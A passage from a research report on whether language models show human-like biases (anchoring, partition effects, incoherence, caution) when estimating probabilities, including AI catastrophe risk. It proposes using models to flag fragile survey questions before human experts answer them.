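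AIRO also measures how the models' risk estimates depend on AI progress. Each model forecasts the top score on an AI capability index six months ahead, then estimates the risk given higher and lower scores. When the models assumed a score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42. If that score represents the upper half of outcomes, the estimates are coherent only if the risk in the lower half averages about 0.27%, or 0.58 times the original.

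Such conditional answers deserve more suspicion than the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the institute's researchers, reports that about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement and were preparing a new benchmark. They also said that a model told to adopt the view that AI will advance quickly just raises all its AI-related estimates, without working out what the view implies. A simulated panel that relies on personas with different opinions about AI could have the same fault.

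### Do models show the same distortions?

#### Anchoring

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models 50 factual questions, each with an anchor that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. Jhang told the models that the anchor came from a random generator. On Jhang's index, 0 means the anchors had no effect and 1 means the estimates differed as much as the anchors did. Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 0.95. The much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low.

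However, a model that can recall the answer does not need an anchor. In a trial run, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer so many of the questions that Jhang excluded them from the formal tests of anchoring. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models with low confidence followed anchors even when their original answers were accurate, while confident models resisted anchors even when their original answers were wrong. Anchors could therefore matter more in a risk assessment than in a quiz, because no model can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe.

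Jhang also tried asking for five weighted estimates instead of one. This lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20, so a remedy that helps one model can harm another.

#### Labels and partitions

In another of Jhang's experiments, models judged which of two options was better in 32 everyday decisions. Marking one option as the status quo or the default had no confirmed effect when the prompt said the mark was random. This is mildly encouraging, but a risk form contains no instruction to ignore the word "deceptive".

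The number of alternatives does affect models, though not always as it affects people. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), a model called Jev answered separate questions about whether each of three mutually exclusive labels applied. Its probabilities added up to 114% on average, and to more than 100% for 159 of 160 items, as support theory would predict for people. A pull toward 50% with a weight of 0.28 would produce the same total, but the probabilities of an event and its opposite would still add up to 100%, and Jev's did not. Jev seems to have given too high a probability to whichever label it was asked about. Qwen3.8-27B erred in the opposite direction, with an average total of 71%.

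*When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (2026) found that regrouping the options also changed the probabilities given by models that make decisions from images. In the smallest model, the inconsistency was largest on questions where no option had a high probability. Similarly, the list of options influences people most when they know little about the subject.

#### Coherence

Potash's models violated the law of total probability, but models can be more coherent than people. Jhang cites a comparison in which GPT-5 broke a rule of probability in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

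Asking questions together or separately also affects the answers. Jhang asked for the probabilities of B and of "A and B", either in separate sessions or together. In GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, asking separately raised "A and B" by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to B. Separate sessions are therefore better for detecting contradictions, because a model given all the questions at once may make its answers consistent.

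#### Caution and convenient numbers

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models' forecasts were generally more cautious than prediction-market prices, even though the prompts included those prices. Claude Sonnet 4 was especially likely to avoid extreme probabilities. A social norm can also produce an even split. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked models and people whether a man or a woman who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor. Claude answered "equally likely" every time and GPT-4o did so 99.8% of the time, compared with 91.3% of people.

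Language models give similar estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the general question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%.

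A strong pull toward 50% can't explain the models' agreement around 10%, because a weight above 0.2 on 50% would have made any answer below 10% impossible. Published surveys are a more likely source, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The newer models agreed more closely with each other than the older ones did. An analyst who counted the 241 answers as independent would greatly overstate the evidence for 10%.

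### Finding fragile questions first

Using language models to test a form before experts see it requires less trust in the models than any other use. The analyst discards their probabilities and notes only which questions gave unstable answers.

For the rewritten question about a second safety test, she could prepare five versions:

- the original, with its two states;
- the same states in reverse order;
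- three states instead of two;
- the original definition under the old name, "Deceptive AI";
- the original with answers in the form "1 in X".

She should run each version several times, because single answers are noisy. In Kauk's data, lasting differences between models and their settings accounted for about 54% of the variation in single answers and 85% of the variation in five-run averages. Five runs of five versions on four models make 100 answers per judgement, so a table of 108 judgements would need 10,800, about a third of the number of calls in Jhang's study. If answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version, she should read the models' reasons and rewrite the question, or use one of her few randomised tests on experts for that question.

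For example, on the ransom payment question described at the start of the report, four of the five simulated experts on each model started from the average over all attacks, unlike the human panel. The researchers found the question's ambiguity by reading the models' reasoning. When they reran the question and asked explicitly for the average among victims who pay, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. The models' estimates didn't need to be accurate for the researchers to find the fault, and an analyst who had run the models first could have fixed the question before the experts answered it.

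A false alarm means some extra rewriting for the analyst, but a missed problem leaves her no worse off as long as she still runs the human tests when the models give stable answers.

### Would the same questions be fragile for people?

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar behaviour in models and people doesn't imply a similar process, so whether the process is similar has to be tested. Researchers could write several dozen new questions in two wordings each and measure how far the change of wording shifts the models' answers. They would then randomly assign the wordings to people and check whether people's answers shift on the same questions. The questions must be new because the models' training data may include accounts of the classic experiments.

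With 64 people per wording and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of each human shift would be about 3.5 points. If the true shifts typically vary by 5 points from question to question, that noise would limit the correlation between model and human shifts to about 0.8, even for models that matched people perfectly. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 30 questions, and a correlation of 0.3 about 85. Either number of questions would need only 128 people, since each person can answer every question in one of its two wordings.

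The researchers should analyse anchors, labels and partitions separately, since models might predict one effect and not another. The size of a shift matters more than its direction for finding fragile questions, so a model like Qwen3.8-27B, which errs in the opposite direction from people, could still identify the right ones. The models should also do better than an experienced analyst who guesses which questions are fragile. A smaller set of questions should go to AI experts, because models that predict what sways the public may not predict what sways specialists.
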